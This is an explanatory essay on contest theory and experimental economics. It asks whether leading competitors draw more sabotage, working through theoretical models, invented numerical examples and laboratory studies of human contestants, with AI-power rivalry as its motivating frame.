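# Do leading competitors attract more sabotage? The evidence and what it says about AI rivalry

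## What does it mean for a leader to attract sabotage, and why might it happen?

A contest, or tournament, is a competition in which prizes depend on relative performance and nobody gets back the effort they put in. Examples include promotions, patent races, elections, lawsuits, wars and most sports. When economists built the standard models of contests, around 1980, they let each competitor choose only how hard to work. But if only relative performance counts, a competitor can also gain by making a rival do worse. Economists call this sabotage, and much of the theory predicts that rivals will aim it at whoever is ahead.

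Writers on the rivalry between AI powers (states, or companies backed by a state, that compete to build the most capable AI systems) often assume that everyone behind the front-runner will attack it. Most of the evidence comes from outside AI, from laboratory games, sport, offices and election campaigns. It is harder to interpret than it looks, partly because "leaders attract sabotage" can mean several things, and partly because contest theory also predicts attacks on the weakest competitors under slightly different rules.

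### What counts as sabotage

The labour economist Edward Lazear, one of the first to model sabotage in contests, described it in 1989 as "any (costly) actions that one worker takes that adversely affect the output of another". Outside the workplace, the term usually means a deliberate, costly act that lowers a rival's chance of winning rather than improving one's own performance. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, give the example of John H. Patterson, owner of the National Cash Register Company, who in the 1890s employed salesmen solely to follow rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into cancelling the orders they had just placed.

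Sabotage can resemble cheating, punishment and spite, but it differs from each. Cheating overlaps with sabotage only in part. A sprinter who takes drugs cheats but sabotages nobody, because the drugs change only the sprinter's own performance, while a boxer who puts an irritant on the gloves to sting an opponent's eyes does both. Sabotage can also be legal, as many attack advertisements are. Punishment is a response to someone who has broken a norm or behaved unfairly, and the punisher often expects no material gain from it. Spite is harm for its own sake. In experiments, some people pay to destroy a stranger's money when it brings them nothing, and they may act exactly as a saboteur would. The difference is that a saboteur expects to profit through a better chance of winning, but an observer usually sees only the act and has to guess at the motive.

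The standard model puts this motive into one line. For a contest with a single winner, Chowdhury and Gürtler write a contestant's expected payoff as

payoff = loser's prize + (chance of winning × prize spread) − cost of effort and sabotage

The prize spread is the difference between what the winner and the losers receive. Everyone gets at least the loser's prize, so contestants compete only for the spread. A saboteur spends time and money, has to hide the sabotage, and risks a penalty if someone finds out. A contestant's chance of winning rises with their own effort and the harm they do to others, and falls with the harm others do to them.

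A contestant who wants the highest payoff goes on sabotaging a given rival until the last bit of harm only just pays for itself:

gain in winning chance from a little more sabotage × prize spread = extra cost of that sabotage

If the drawbacks of even a little sabotage outweigh the benefit to the saboteur, there will be none. A larger prize spread should produce more sabotage. But when there is one prize, the spread is the same whichever of two rivals the saboteur attacks, so it gives no reason to prefer one victim over the other. That choice, which the literature calls target choice, depends on how much each attack would improve the saboteur's chance of winning and on the attack's drawbacks.

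### Why the strongest rival might draw fire

The oldest version of the argument comes from Martin Shubik's 1954 analysis of the "truel", a duel with three people. He found that the best shot is not necessarily the most likely to survive, because the other two have reason to shoot at the best shot first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three people fire at once, hit their targets 80, 70 and 60 per cent of the time, and each aim at the more dangerous of the other two. Both weaker shots fire at the best one, who has a 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 per cent, chance of surviving the first volley. The second-best faces fire only from the best and has a 20 per cent chance, while the worst is certain to survive it because nobody fires at them.

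Sabotage rarely removes a rival, so the argument needs restating for contests in which it only weakens them. Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, did this for a promotion contest among three or more colleagues who know one another's abilities. Each colleague's output is what they produce through work, minus what the others destroy, plus luck, and the highest output wins. Everyone acts once and at the same time, so no one can retaliate. Münster proved that destroying one unit of a stronger rival's output raises the saboteur's chance of winning by more than destroying one unit of a weaker rival's.

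This is because the winner has to beat everybody. Overtaking the strong rival is more useful because a contestant who does so will probably beat the weak one too, while a contestant who overtakes the weak rival will probably still lose to the strong one. The proof requires a technical condition on how luck is distributed, which most commonly used probability distributions satisfy.

In Münster's model, contestants with higher expected output suffer at least as much sabotage from each rival as those with lower output, and strictly more if there is any. If harm subtracts from output one for one, and a saboteur's costs depend only on the total harm done, everyone ends up with the same chance of winning, provided that abilities do not differ too much. Münster found that each of three contestants can still win a third of the time when work and sabotage both cost one of them two and a half times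 as much as the other two. The most able contestants may then prefer not to enter. Because sabotage can even out the contestants' chances, final results are a poor guide to who was strong, and a test of the theory has to use a measure of strength taken before the sabotage began.

Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, had already concluded from a slightly different model that abler members of an organisation face more attacks. Chen assumed that each further attack on the same person does less damage than the one before. Münster points out that the contestant with the highest expected output is then no longer certain to suffer the most. In Chen's model, the total attack on someone rises with their ability at the work relative to their ability at sabotage.

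### An illustration: the target depends on how the harm works

An invented example with small numbers shows how much the prediction depends on its assumptions. Three players have scores of 5, 3 and 2, and each wins with a probability equal to their share of the total. The player with a score of 2 is considering whom to harm.

| What the player on 2 does | Chance of the player on 5 | Chance of the player on 3 | Chance of the player on 2 |
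|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Takes one point from the leader | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| Takes one point from the middle player | 0.556 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Halves the leader's score | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.267 |
| Halves the middle player's score | 0.588 | 0.176 | 0.235 |

Suppose three players have scores of 5, 3 and 2, and each player's chance of winning is their share of the total. If sabotage removes a fixed number of points, such as one, the player with 2 gains equally from attacking either rival, because the total falls from 10 to 9 and their chance rises from 0.2 to 0.222 in both cases. If sabotage halves a score, the leader is the better target, because half of 5 is more than half of 3. With a prize spread of 100, halving the leader's score is worth 6.7 to the saboteur, and halving the middle player's is worth 3.5. If either attack costs 5, only attacking the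 leader is worthwhile.

Real sabotage can destroy a fixed amount or a share of what the victim has. Burning down one warehouse destroys roughly the same quantity whoever owns it, whereas a computer worm that spreads through a whole network destroys the most for whoever has the most. Saboteurs in Münster's model destroy fixed units of output, but his result belongs with the halving rows in the table. If luck in his model follows a Gumbel distribution, the model becomes a contest of shares like the one in the table, and destroying a unit of output divides the victim's score by a fixed factor.

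The prediction can also fail if the leader is harder to sabotage. Suppose the leader has invested in protection, so that the effort that would halve the middle player's score cuts the leader's by only a quarter. Attacking the leader now raises the saboteur's chance of winning to 0.229, less than the 0.235 from attacking the middle player. Münster considers the same possibility in terms of "easy victims", contestants who are simple to harm, perhaps because they are new and depend on colleagues for information. They have lower chances of winning, and of two contestants who behave alike, the easier victim suffers more. Strength and vulnerability are separate reasons for becoming a target, so a leader's strength can attract sabotage while its protection deters it.

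In the table, when the player on 2 halves the leader's score, the player on 3 gains 10 percentage points without doing anything, while the saboteur bears the whole burden and gains less than 7. Harming the leader benefits all the other contestants, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to do it. More rivals therefore don't necessarily mean more attacks on the leader. With many contestants, most of the benefit goes to bystanders, and several models predict that sabotage declines or disappears.

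### Ahead in ability, or ahead on the scoreboard

So far "strong" has meant able, but a weak football team can lead a strong one for an hour. The favourite and the underdog are the contestants with the higher and lower ability, or chance of winning, before the contest starts. The leader and the laggard are the contestants ahead and behind at a given moment, whatever their ability. A calculating saboteur should care about where each rival is likely to finish, which depends on both ability and current position. A lucky underdog with a narrow early lead may therefore be less of a threat than the favourite just behind.

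In *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments*, Gürtler and Münster (2010) isolated the effect of the current score by modeling three equally able players who compete over two rounds. In each round, a player can take one step forward at no cost and can pay less than an eighteenth of the prize to push one rival back a step. Whoever is in front at the end wins, and ties are broken at random.

Sabotage in the final round depends on the size of the lead. If the leader starts the round one step ahead of two tied rivals, both push the leader back, and the leader is certain to lose. If the lead is two steps, the rivals still attack, but the leader can push one of them back, tie with the other and win half the time. (A two-step lead also allows an equilibrium with no sabotage, since neither rival gains by attacking alone.) If the lead is three steps, the attacks stop because the leader would win anyway. The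 model therefore predicts most sabotage against a leader who is still within reach, meaning that rivals can overturn the lead before the contest ends, and none once the lead is safe. This is a sharper test of the theory than whether leaders suffer more, because resentment of success could also make leaders suffer more but would not obviously vanish once the lead was safe.

Players who foresee this may not want to lead. Gürtler and Münster describe an equilibrium in which three players start level and nobody takes the free step in the first round, because it would only make them a target in the second. They acknowledge other equilibria, including one in which everyone steps forward, but prefer the first because they consider the leader the obvious target for rivals to settle on. This is a judgement about psychology that doesn't follow from the mathematics, and laboratory experiments have since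 tested it.

They also list the conditions the argument requires: a single winner's prize, at least three players, a lead that is within reach, and players who can see who is in front. These conditions help in judging external validity, the degree to which a finding holds for people, stakes and settings other than those studied. If rivals cannot tell who leads, or if coming second is nearly as good as winning, this theory gives no reason to expect more sabotage against the leader.

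### When the theory points at somebody else

Theorists have also found ordinary conditions under which players sabotage someone other than the leader. One arises in the model just described, when two players start the first round one step ahead of the third. If the gap were still one step at the start of the final round, all sabotage would target the two front-runners, and the underdog would win half the time, against a quarter for each of them. The front-runners therefore have a reason to put the underdog out of contention early. With a prize of 100 and a sabotage cost of 5 (figures chosen for illustration), Gürtler and Münster's formulas imply that each front-runner attacks the underdog in the first round with a probability of about 90 per cent, while the underdog attacks each front-runner with a probability of about 8 per cent. Because the main target can shift from the weakest player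 early on to the front-runners later, a study that looked at only one phase would miss part of the pattern.

In a knockout competition, the favourite can be the one who sabotages. *Sabotaging Potential Rivals* (Amegashie and Runkel, 2005) models two semi-finals and a final among four players of different strength. Before play begins, each player may secretly or openly help the weaker player in the other semi-final, which harms the stronger one. When the strongest player meets the third-strongest in one semi-final and the second-strongest meets the weakest in the other, there is an equilibrium in which only the strongest interferes. If the gaps between players are equal, this help is enough for the weakest to beat the second-strongest about 71 per cent of the time. If the two strongest meet in the same semi-final, nobody interferes. The victim is still a dangerous rival, so the model fits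 the idea that saboteurs target the greatest threat, but it contradicts the idea that sabotage comes from those who are behind.

When teams compete, the weaker member may be a better target for sabotage than the stronger. *A Note on Sabotage in Collective Tournaments* (Gürtler, 2005) models teams with one more able and one less able member, and finds that opponents direct all their sabotage at the less able. The more able member works harder, and because returns to effort diminish, losing a little of a large effort reduces the team's output less than losing a little of a small one. The members' efforts also reinforce each other, so the weaker member's contribution is worth more for having a strong partner. In Gürtler's example, the members' efforts are 5 and 2, and an opponent can reduce either by 1. The part of the team's output that depends on the product of the two efforts falls from 10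 to 8 if the opponent harms the stronger member, and from 10 to 5 if it harms the weaker. The result depends on both assumptions, and would not apply to a team in which one star does nearly everything. But many organisations do depend on a weak link, and attacking it may be the most effective way to harm a leading team. Such an attack counts as sabotage of the leader if we compare teams, even though the person it targets is the weaker member.

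Whom contestants sabotage also depends on how the prizes are divided. *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* (Huang, Hsueh and Zhao, 2024) models a contest with three contestants and three prizes. If only first place pays, each contestant does best by sabotaging the stronger of the two rivals. If first and second place pay the same and only last place loses, each does best by sabotaging the weaker one, given a standard assumption about luck, because someone who only needs to avoid finishing last gains most by making sure that another person does. Firms that dismiss their worst performers every year run this kind of contest, and arguably so do many rivalries in which surviving matters more than coming first. Between these two cases, the best target depends on the distribution of luck and on how the gap between the first and second prizes compares with the gap between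 the second and third. People who predict attacks on a leader are therefore assuming, often without saying so, that first place is worth far more than second.

### Three claims that sound alike

Reports that leaders attract sabotage can refer to any of three findings:

- weaker competitors sabotage more than stronger ones;
- stronger opponents suffer more sabotage than weaker ones;
- a saboteur who can choose between rivals picks the leader.

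Weaker competitors could commit more sabotage without stronger ones attracting more of it, and vice versa. An underdog may sabotage more because it gains less from honest effort, an explanation that Prinz, Gürtler and colleagues applied to football in *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogenous Contestants*. That explanation does not require the underdog to prefer a strong victim. In the knockout model, the saboteur is the strongest player in the field, and it targets the most dangerous potential opponent.

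When a contest has only two sides, saying that the underdog sabotages more is the same as saying that the favourite is sabotaged more. If the underdog in a football match commits 14 fouls and the favourite 10, then the favourite has suffered 14 and the underdog 10. A researcher can learn more by following the same team through matches against strong and weak opponents. If the team fouls strong opponents more, then the opponent's strength makes a difference. But the team never chose between two victims, because it faced only one opponent in each match, and it may have fouled strong opponents more because they are harder to stop by fair means.

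A study can show which rivals contestants target only if there are at least three contestants and each can choose whom to harm. Their choices should be compared with random targeting. With three contestants, a trailing contestant who picks a victim at random hits the leader half the time; with five, a quarter of the time. The leader's share of all attacks is lower because leaders do not attack themselves. If three contestants each make one attack at random, the leader receives one of the three on average. If they all attack their strongest rival, the leader receives two and the runner-up receives one, so two thirds is the largest share the leader can receive in this case.

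Chowdhury and Gürtler conclude in their survey that most sabotage is aimed at the ablest contestant. "Aimed" suggests that saboteurs chose their victim, but much of the survey's evidence comes from two-sided contests such as judo bouts, football matches and two-player laboratory games. Those studies can show that strong contestants suffer more sabotage, but not that anyone singled them out, because each side has only one opponent to sabotage.

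A further difficulty, even in contests with many participants, is that competitors who are ahead usually offer more occasions for sabotage, whatever their rivals think of them. A contestant's exposure is the number of such occasions. In football it is roughly the time a team spends on the ball, since players mostly foul whoever has it. In a combat sport it might be the number of attacks a fighter launches. Suppose the ball is in play for 60 minutes. The better team has it for 40 minutes and suffers 16 fouls, while the weaker team has it for 20 and suffers 8. The better team has suffered twice as many fouls, but both teams were fouled once for every two and a half minutes on the ball, so there is no sign that opponents treated the better team more harshly.

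The same problem arises outside sport. A large company has more staff to poach and more computers to break into than a small one, and journalists are more likely to hear about it when something goes wrong. Researchers can count sabotage per occasion, if they have the data. They can also look for a natural experiment, a change or difference in conditions that they did not arrange but can use to isolate a cause. An example is a new rule that raises the value of winning but leaves the contestants as they were. This method can still mislead, because the rule may also change how often each side attacks. Which count matters depends on the question. A leader deciding how much to spend on guards needs the total number of attacks, including those that come merely from being large and busy. Someone who wants to know whether rivals act in order to bring the leader down needs the rate per occasion, and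 needs to know who else the rivals could have attacked.

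## Do laboratory contestants single out the strongest rival?

Laboratory experiments avoid several problems that make sabotage hard to count elsewhere. Experimenters decide who is strong, give every participant the same number of chances to harm each rival, and see every attack, including those the victim never traces. In groups of three or more, they can also see whom a saboteur spares. Few experiments have used these advantages to compare strong and weak targets. The most detailed comparison is in *Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests* (Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2004).

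### A contest in groups of three

Ninety students at the University of Bonn competed in fixed groups of three for 30 rounds. Differences in ability were represented by the cost of effort, with underdogs paying 40 per cent more per unit than favourites. Ten groups had one favourite and two underdogs, ten had two favourites and one underdog, and ten had three equally able members.

In the first stage of each round, each student gave each of the other two a letter, A or B. A B made the recipient's effort more expensive and cost the sender 5 talers, the laboratory's currency, while an A had no effect. The instructions avoided the words "sabotage", "contest" and "prize". After seeing everyone's costs, but not who had raised them, students chose an effort between 0 and 300 in the second stage. The winner was drawn by a wheel of fortune with slices proportional to the three efforts, and received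 1,500 talers while the others received 500. At 1,200 talers to the euro, winning a round was worth 83 cents more than losing it, and sending a B cost less than half a cent.

A further 90 students played the same three versions with one change: after the first stage they learned who had sent them a B.

Sabotage was so cheap that purely selfish players should, in theory, send a B to everyone in every round. If they did, everyone's costs would rise by 40 per cent, their chances of winning would not change, and each player would end up 10 talers poorer. The students did much less damage than that. When saboteurs stayed hidden, equally able players sent a B in 48 per cent of possible cases. In every version, all three members attacked everyone in 12 per cent of contests or fewer.

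The results partly support the idea that strong contestants attract sabotage. When saboteurs were hidden, a lone favourite received 73.67 per cent of the possible sabotage, while each of the two underdogs received 58.33 per cent. The difference was significant at the 1 per cent level, meaning that chance alone would produce one so large less than once in a hundred times. But in groups with two favourites and one underdog, the rates were almost equal, at 55.33 per cent for each favourite and 54.50 per cent for the underdog.

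### How much of the gap is target choice?

The 15.3-point gap in the first of these groups overstates how far the underdogs singled out the favourite, because the favourite faced two underdogs, while each underdog faced only one other underdog and the favourite, who sabotaged least. Underdogs sent the favourite a B 73.67 per cent of the time and each other one 66.83 per cent of the time. The favourite sent one to each underdog only 49.83 per cent of the time, which brought the average rate for an underdog down to 58.33 per cent.

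Suppose the favourite had attacked underdogs as often as they attacked each other. Each underdog would then have received 66.83 per cent, so the gap splits into two parts:

73.67 − 66.83 = 6.8 points from the underdogs' choice of target

66.83 − 58.33 = 8.5 points from the favourite's lower activity

So more than half of the gap arises because the group's least active saboteur cannot attack themselves. The other 6.8 points reflect the underdogs' preference for attacking the favourite, and Harbring and colleagues found that this difference was not statistically significant.

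The same arithmetic explains why the gap almost disappeared with two favourites. The favourites attacked each other 61.17 per cent of the time and the underdog 54.50 per cent, so they targeted the stronger rival more often by 6.7 points, about the same margin as the underdogs had. But the underdog was now the least active saboteur and attacked each favourite only 49.50 per cent of the time, which lowered the average rate of attacks on each favourite by 5.8 points.

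The table gives both measures for all four mixed versions. It covers only saboteurs who had one stronger and one weaker rival, because a lone favourite or lone underdog faced two identical rivals.

| Version | Saboteurs | Attacked the favourite | Attacked the underdog | Preference for the favourite (points) | Extra sabotage a favourite received (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One favourite, saboteurs hidden | Underdogs | 73.67% | 66.83% | 6.8 | 15.3 |
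| Two favourites, saboteurs hidden | Favourites | 61.17% | 54.50% | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| One favourite, saboteurs revealed | Underdogs | 55.67% | 41.83% | 13.8 | 4.4 |
| Two favourites, saboteurs revealed | Favourites | 41.83% | 36.33% | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The two measures can move in opposite directions. In groups with one favourite, when students could see who had attacked them, the extra sabotage the favourite received fell from 15.3 points to 4.4, while the underdogs' preference for attacking the favourite doubled. The favourite had become the most active saboteur, at 60.67 per cent, which raised the amount of sabotage underdogs received. Counting only the attacks each player received would wrongly suggest that underdogs had become less inclined to attack the favourite.

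All four preferences are for the stronger rival, but the evidence for each is weak. The 13.8-point difference is significant at the 5 per cent level and the 6.7-point difference only at the 10 per cent level, both in one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. With ten groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a real preference of 6 or 7 points. The test was also meant for separate samples, but both rates came from the same ten groups. A test that compared the two rates within each group might have been more sensitive.

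When saboteurs were hidden, 52 per cent of underdogs' attacks hit the favourite, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random targeting. This comparison probably understates their preference, because attacking both rivals was cheap and an underdog who did so showed no preference between them. The 6.8-point gap between how often underdogs attacked the favourite and how often they attacked the other underdog comes entirely from rounds in which they attacked only one rival. Underdogs did this 27 per cent of the time after a round in which they had suffered exactly one attack. If the rate was similar in other rounds, they attacked only the favourite in about 17 per cent of rounds and only the other underdog in about 10 per cent. On this rough estimate, underdogs who attacked only one rival chose the favourite about five times in eight.

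### The payoffs favoured attacking the weaker rival

Harbring and colleagues expected underdogs to form an unspoken alliance against the favourite, in line with Chen's theoretical result that abler people face more attacks. The payoffs in their own experiment, however, made the weaker rival a slightly better target. Each B added 0.4 talers to what a favourite paid per unit of effort, but 0.56 talers to what an underdog paid, because it raised both by the same proportion and the underdog's cost was higher to begin with. If everyone then chooses the effort that earns them most, their formulas imply that

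chance of winning = 1 − 2 × own cost per unit of effort ÷ sum of all three players' costs

A saboteur cannot lower their own cost, so the best attack is the one that adds most to the sum of the contestants' costs. In a group of one favourite and two underdogs where everyone attacks everyone, the favourite's cost is 2.8 talers and each underdog's is 3.92, which gives each underdog a 26.3 per cent chance of winning. An underdog's chance would fall to 23.4 per cent if they spared the favourite and to 22.2 per cent if they spared the other underdog. In expected earnings, attacking the favourite is worth 14 talers and attacking the other underdog is worth 20. Each attack costs 5 talers, so the theory predicts both.

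The students' mild preference for attacking the stronger rival would therefore have gone against their financial interest if they had chosen their efforts as the theory assumes. Their effort did rise and fall with costs in the predicted directions, but it was consistently higher than predicted. Underdogs in these groups, for example, chose 89 units on average, not the predicted 49. This makes the true value of each attack uncertain. Still, the experiment is a poor test of whether people target the strongest rival when that pays best, because the payoffs did not clearly reward doing so. The students may have had a simpler habit of attacking whoever looked most likely to win.

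The number of favourites in a group affected sabotage more than whether the target was a favourite or an underdog. When players could not see who had attacked them, underdogs attacked a lone favourite 73.67 per cent of the time but each of two favourites only 49.50 per cent. Harbring and colleagues attribute this to underdogs giving up, on sabotage as well as on winning, when they face two stronger rivals. Favourites also attacked each other more in groups with two favourites (61.17 per cent) than in groups with three (48 per cent), perhaps because two favourites stand out as the likely winners. Both differences were significant at the 5 per cent level, but only the first persisted, in weaker form, when players could see who had attacked them. Favourites then attacked each other less in groups with two favourites (41.83 per cent) than in groups with three (54.44 per cent).

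### When victims know who attacked them

Revealing the saboteurs reduced sabotage only in mixed groups, and only among the two players of the same type. In groups with two favourites, the favourites' rate fell from 57.83 to 39.08 per cent, and in groups with two underdogs, the underdogs' rate fell from 70.25 to 48.75 per cent. The third player's rate did not change significantly in either case. In groups of three equals, the rate rose from 48 to 54.44 per cent.

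Players also retaliated. In all three versions, they attacked a rival more often if that rival had attacked them in the previous round, and in the mixed groups this was significant at the 1 per cent level. Revealing who the saboteurs were made retaliation more precise. Players who received two Bs, or none, could already work out what each rival had done, so the new information mattered only after a single attack. When favourites in two-favourite groups suffered one attack from a hidden saboteur, they attacked both rivals in the next round 46 per cent of the time. When they could see who had attacked them, this fell to 21 per cent, and the share of rounds in which they attacked just one rival rose from 25 to 40 per cent. Underdogs in two-underdog groups changed in the same way. Some of the sabotage in the hidden version was apparently revenge that also hit a rival who had not attacked.

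Harbring and colleagues suggest that a lone player responded less to the information because people dislike treating two equals differently. An underdog attacked by one of two favourites tended to hit back at both, whether or not the underdog knew which one was responsible.

Retaliation could also explain the experiment's strongest sign of target choice, the underdogs' 13.8-point preference for attacking the favourite when saboteurs were visible. In those groups the favourite attacked each underdog 60.67 per cent of the time, while underdogs attacked each other 41.83 per cent of the time. Underdogs who simply hit back at whoever had hit them would have attacked the favourite more, even if they cared nothing about its strength. The favourite may also have been retaliating, so we cannot tell from the totals who started it. The underdogs' preference grew because they cut their attacks on each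 other by 25 points and their attacks on the favourite by only 18. Either a truce between underdogs or a judgement that the favourite was the greater threat would produce that result.

Visible saboteurs might have another reason to hold back besides fear of revenge. *Peer Evaluation Tournaments* (Dufwenberg, Görlitz and Gravert, 2024) models contests in which players judge one another's work and can cheat in their reports, weighing the pleasure of winning against the discomfort of being identified as cheats. That discomfort was probably weak in the Bonn experiment, where players knew one another only as blue, red or yellow and could not talk. It could be much stronger among colleagues who meet every day.

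### A lead gained during play

A favourite in the Bonn experiment was strong from the start and stayed so for 30 rounds. *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage* (Gürtler, Münster and Nieken, 2013) instead examined leads that contestants build up as they compete. Its experiment used three-person contests with more than one round to test the prediction that rivals sabotage a leader they can still catch, and that contestants who expect this hold back early on.

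The results supported both parts of the prediction. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, players who were ahead at the start of the final round suffered more sabotage than the others, and the prospect of later sabotage weakened the incentive to work early. When the experimenters hid the intermediate scores, so that nobody could tell whom to attack, players put more productive effort into the early rounds.

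As in Bonn, the leader may have suffered more sabotage partly because the leader attacked less than the followers did. Chowdhury and Gürtler report only that leaders suffered more, without the amounts, so we can't separate this effect from rivals choosing to target the leader, which the Bonn figures let us do.

Contestants choose how hard to work in the opening round before anyone is ahead, so the rise in early effort when scores are secret probably means they expect a visible lead to attract sabotage. The rise doesn't measure how often leaders are attacked, but a contestant who holds back for fear of sabotage produces less even if no attack comes.

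Secrecy does not always protect the strongest contestants. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that when the same people compete repeatedly, they learn who won earlier contests and can guess who is strong. They suggest occasionally bringing in new contestants of unknown ability. Hiding the scores would not protect the favourites in Bonn either, because their advantage was part of the rules.

### When there is only one rival

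Many other laboratory contests have just two players, so they cannot show which rival a contestant would choose to sabotage. In *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments*, Vandegrift and Yavas (2010) had participants perform a real task, so the differences in ability were real and not assigned by the experimenters. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, the better players in these contests suffered heavier sabotage.

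Vandegrift and Yavas also compared participants who faced the same opponent every time with participants who faced a new one in each contest. Those with a fixed opponent sabotaged less often, but did more of it when they did, and used it much less effectively. Performance was also lower, because the less able participants did poorly. The Bonn groups kept the same members for all 30 rounds, so their rates of sabotage may differ from those among strangers who meet once. A fixed opponent also gives a weak player time to learn that they are likely to lose, but it is unclear whether this is why performance was lower.

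The simplest theory of a two-person contest gives no reason to expect more sabotage against the better player. *The Lifecycle of Affirmative Action Policies and Its Effect on Effort* (Chowdhury, Danilov and Kocher, 2023) sets out such a model, in which a player's score is the sum of ability, effort and luck, minus the harm the opponent does. When one player has more ability, a little sabotage by either player changes the result only if luck brings their scores almost level. The chance of that is the same for both players, so they sabotage each other equally if they face the same costs. Narrowing the gap in ability should make both sabotage more, because a near-tie becomes more likely.

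Their experiment tested this by having people of different ability compete at a real task, with and without either a head start for the underdog or a handicap for the favourite. The model predicted that introducing these measures would increase sabotage, but it did not, and sabotage fell with a head start. Removing the measures widened the gap again, which should have reduced sabotage, but significantly increased it. Both favourites and underdogs became more destructive, so the increase was not just weaker contestants attacking stronger ones. The same gap in ability can evidently produce different amounts of sabotage depending on what the contestants have experienced before.

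In two-person contests, one group may also suffer more sabotage simply because its opponents sabotage more. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe an experiment by Dato and Nieken in which men sabotaged their opponents more than women did and, in contests between men and women, women suffered more sabotage than men. Because the women in those mixed contests all faced men, they would have suffered more even if men sabotaged other men just as much. Better players may likewise suffer more because weaker players, whom they tend to face, sabotage more against any opponent.

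### Sabotage by people who are doing well

In *When individual goal pursuit turns competitive*, Huang, Lin and Zhang (2019) studied people who pursue their own goals alongside others with similar ones, as students and members of fitness classes do. Across six experiments, participants close to their goal were more likely than those at the beginning to see the situation as a competition and to sabotage others when they could, for instance by choosing games that hurt others' prospects or difficult questions for fellow students. Once they felt they had the upper hand, they put less effort into their own goal.

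*The Cersei Effect* (Kiger, 2019), an article for Stanford's business school, describes an experiment in which participants worked in pairs and everyone who reached a set score would earn a gift card. Beating a partner earned nothing extra, yet some participants chose games in which they expected to do so, even when this lowered their own score. The researchers attributed this to participants feeling sure they would reach their goal, which shifted their attention from the goal to their partner.

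By contest theorists' definition, this is closer to spite than to sabotage, because harming the partner did not improve anyone's chance of a prize. The experiments also compared saboteurs at different stages without letting them choose between a stronger and a weaker victim, so they cannot show whether leaders attract attacks. However, they do count against the assumption that destructive behaviour comes mainly from those who are losing, as does the behaviour of the lone favourite in Bonn, who attacked more than the underdogs did once saboteurs were visible.

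### Which rival stands in the way

Experiments on quotas suggest that the rules of a contest can change whom contestants see as their main rival. A quota reserves some of the prizes for a disadvantaged group, so members of that group may compete more with each other than with the strongest contestant. Chowdhury and colleagues cite an experiment by Leibbrandt and colleagues (2018) in which participants reviewed one another's work. Introducing quotas for women could increase distorted reviews against women, mostly by other women. This is consistent with women attacking their closest competitors for a reserved place. But Chowdhury and colleagues also cite Petters and Schröder (2020), who found that quotas intensified sabotage by disadvantaged contestants against advantaged ones, even though the quota had already made the advantaged contestants less of an obstacle.

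## Why do laboratory contestants sabotage at all?

The Bonn students attacked favourites slightly more often than underdogs, even though attacking an underdog probably paid a little better, so money alone may not explain their choice of targets. Contestants who sabotage to win a prize should respond to its size and to the threat a rival poses, but envious or frightened contestants may not, so predicting sabotage depends on knowing the motive. Experimenters can look for motives such as envy and fear by removing the prize and measuring how much sabotage remains.

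### Sabotage for a prize

Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, ran an experiment with 336 students, 240 of whom played versions that allowed sabotage. Students stayed in the same group of four for 30 rounds. One member acted as an employer and chose to pay the other three either equal wages or a higher wage for whoever produced most. The higher wage exceeded the others by between 48 and 192 talers (24 to 96 cents). Each worker then chose a level of effort and a level of sabotage, from 0 to 50 units. Every unit of sabotage took one unit of output from both rivals, and luck could raise or lower anyone's output by up to 60 units.

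Under these rules, an extra unit of sabotage among evenly matched workers raises the saboteur's chance of winning by 1/120, and it costs a tenth of the amount already chosen. A worker who cares only about money therefore stops where

prize spread ÷ 120 = sabotage ÷ 10, which gives sabotage = prize spread ÷ 12

That means no sabotage under equal wages, 4 units at the smallest spread and 16 at the largest. The students' sabotage rose with the spread, but more slowly than predicted. Compared with equal wages, it was 4.4 units higher at the smallest spread, about as predicted, but only 8.2 units higher at the largest, which was four times as wide. The employers chose the spreads, so groups with large spreads may have differed from the others in ways that also affected sabotage. The experiment measures how much workers sabotage but not whom they choose to target, because the workers were equally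 able and every attack hit both rivals.

People still sabotaged under equal wages, when doing so could only lose them money. With neutral instructions, sabotage averaged 5.7 units under equal wages and 11.0 when there was a prize. When the instructions instead described employers and employees and called sabotage by its name, the overall average fell from 9.5 to 7.1 units. Most of the drop came under equal wages, where sabotage fell from 5.7 to 2.3 units. With a prize it fell only from 11.0 to 9.9, which could easily be chance. Shame at the word "sabotage" may have deterred pointless harm more than profitable harm, although the new instructions changed the whole setting and not just that word.

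Groups that could exchange messages averaged only 4.4 units of sabotage, partly because many of them settled on high equal wages and so had no prize to compete for. The reduction had disappeared by the last round, when nobody had future cooperation to protect.

### Marking down a rival's work

Colleagues who want a promotion can easily belittle each other's work, though they seldom destroy it. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, had 160 students, in sessions of eight, spend half an hour printing letters and addressing envelopes by hand. Afterwards each participant counted the envelopes in everyone else's box and rated the quality of one of them from 0 to 1. A postal worker hired by the researchers did the same as an impartial check. Participants earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. In half the sessions the top producer also received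 $25, and in half of those sessions the other participants' assessments helped decide who won it.

When these assessments counted towards the bonus, participants credited one another with an average of 7.6 quality-adjusted envelopes, while the postal worker's figure was 9.6. They also took off almost one envelope when there was a bonus but their assessments didn't affect it. Without a bonus they were, if anything, slightly generous. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that an emotional reaction to competing accounts for 47 per cent of the sabotage and calculation for the rest. This split is rough, because it assumes that the two motives simply add together and because the shortfall of almost one envelope is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

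Participants had the best chance of winning if they reported zero for every rival, but only nine of about 280 counts were zero. They undercounted rivals who had produced more than they had, by about one envelope for a rival who was four ahead. This is evidence about who gets sabotaged, because each participant assessed seven rivals and could treat them differently. But slow workers have more rivals ahead of them, so the estimate would look much the same if slow workers undercounted everyone.

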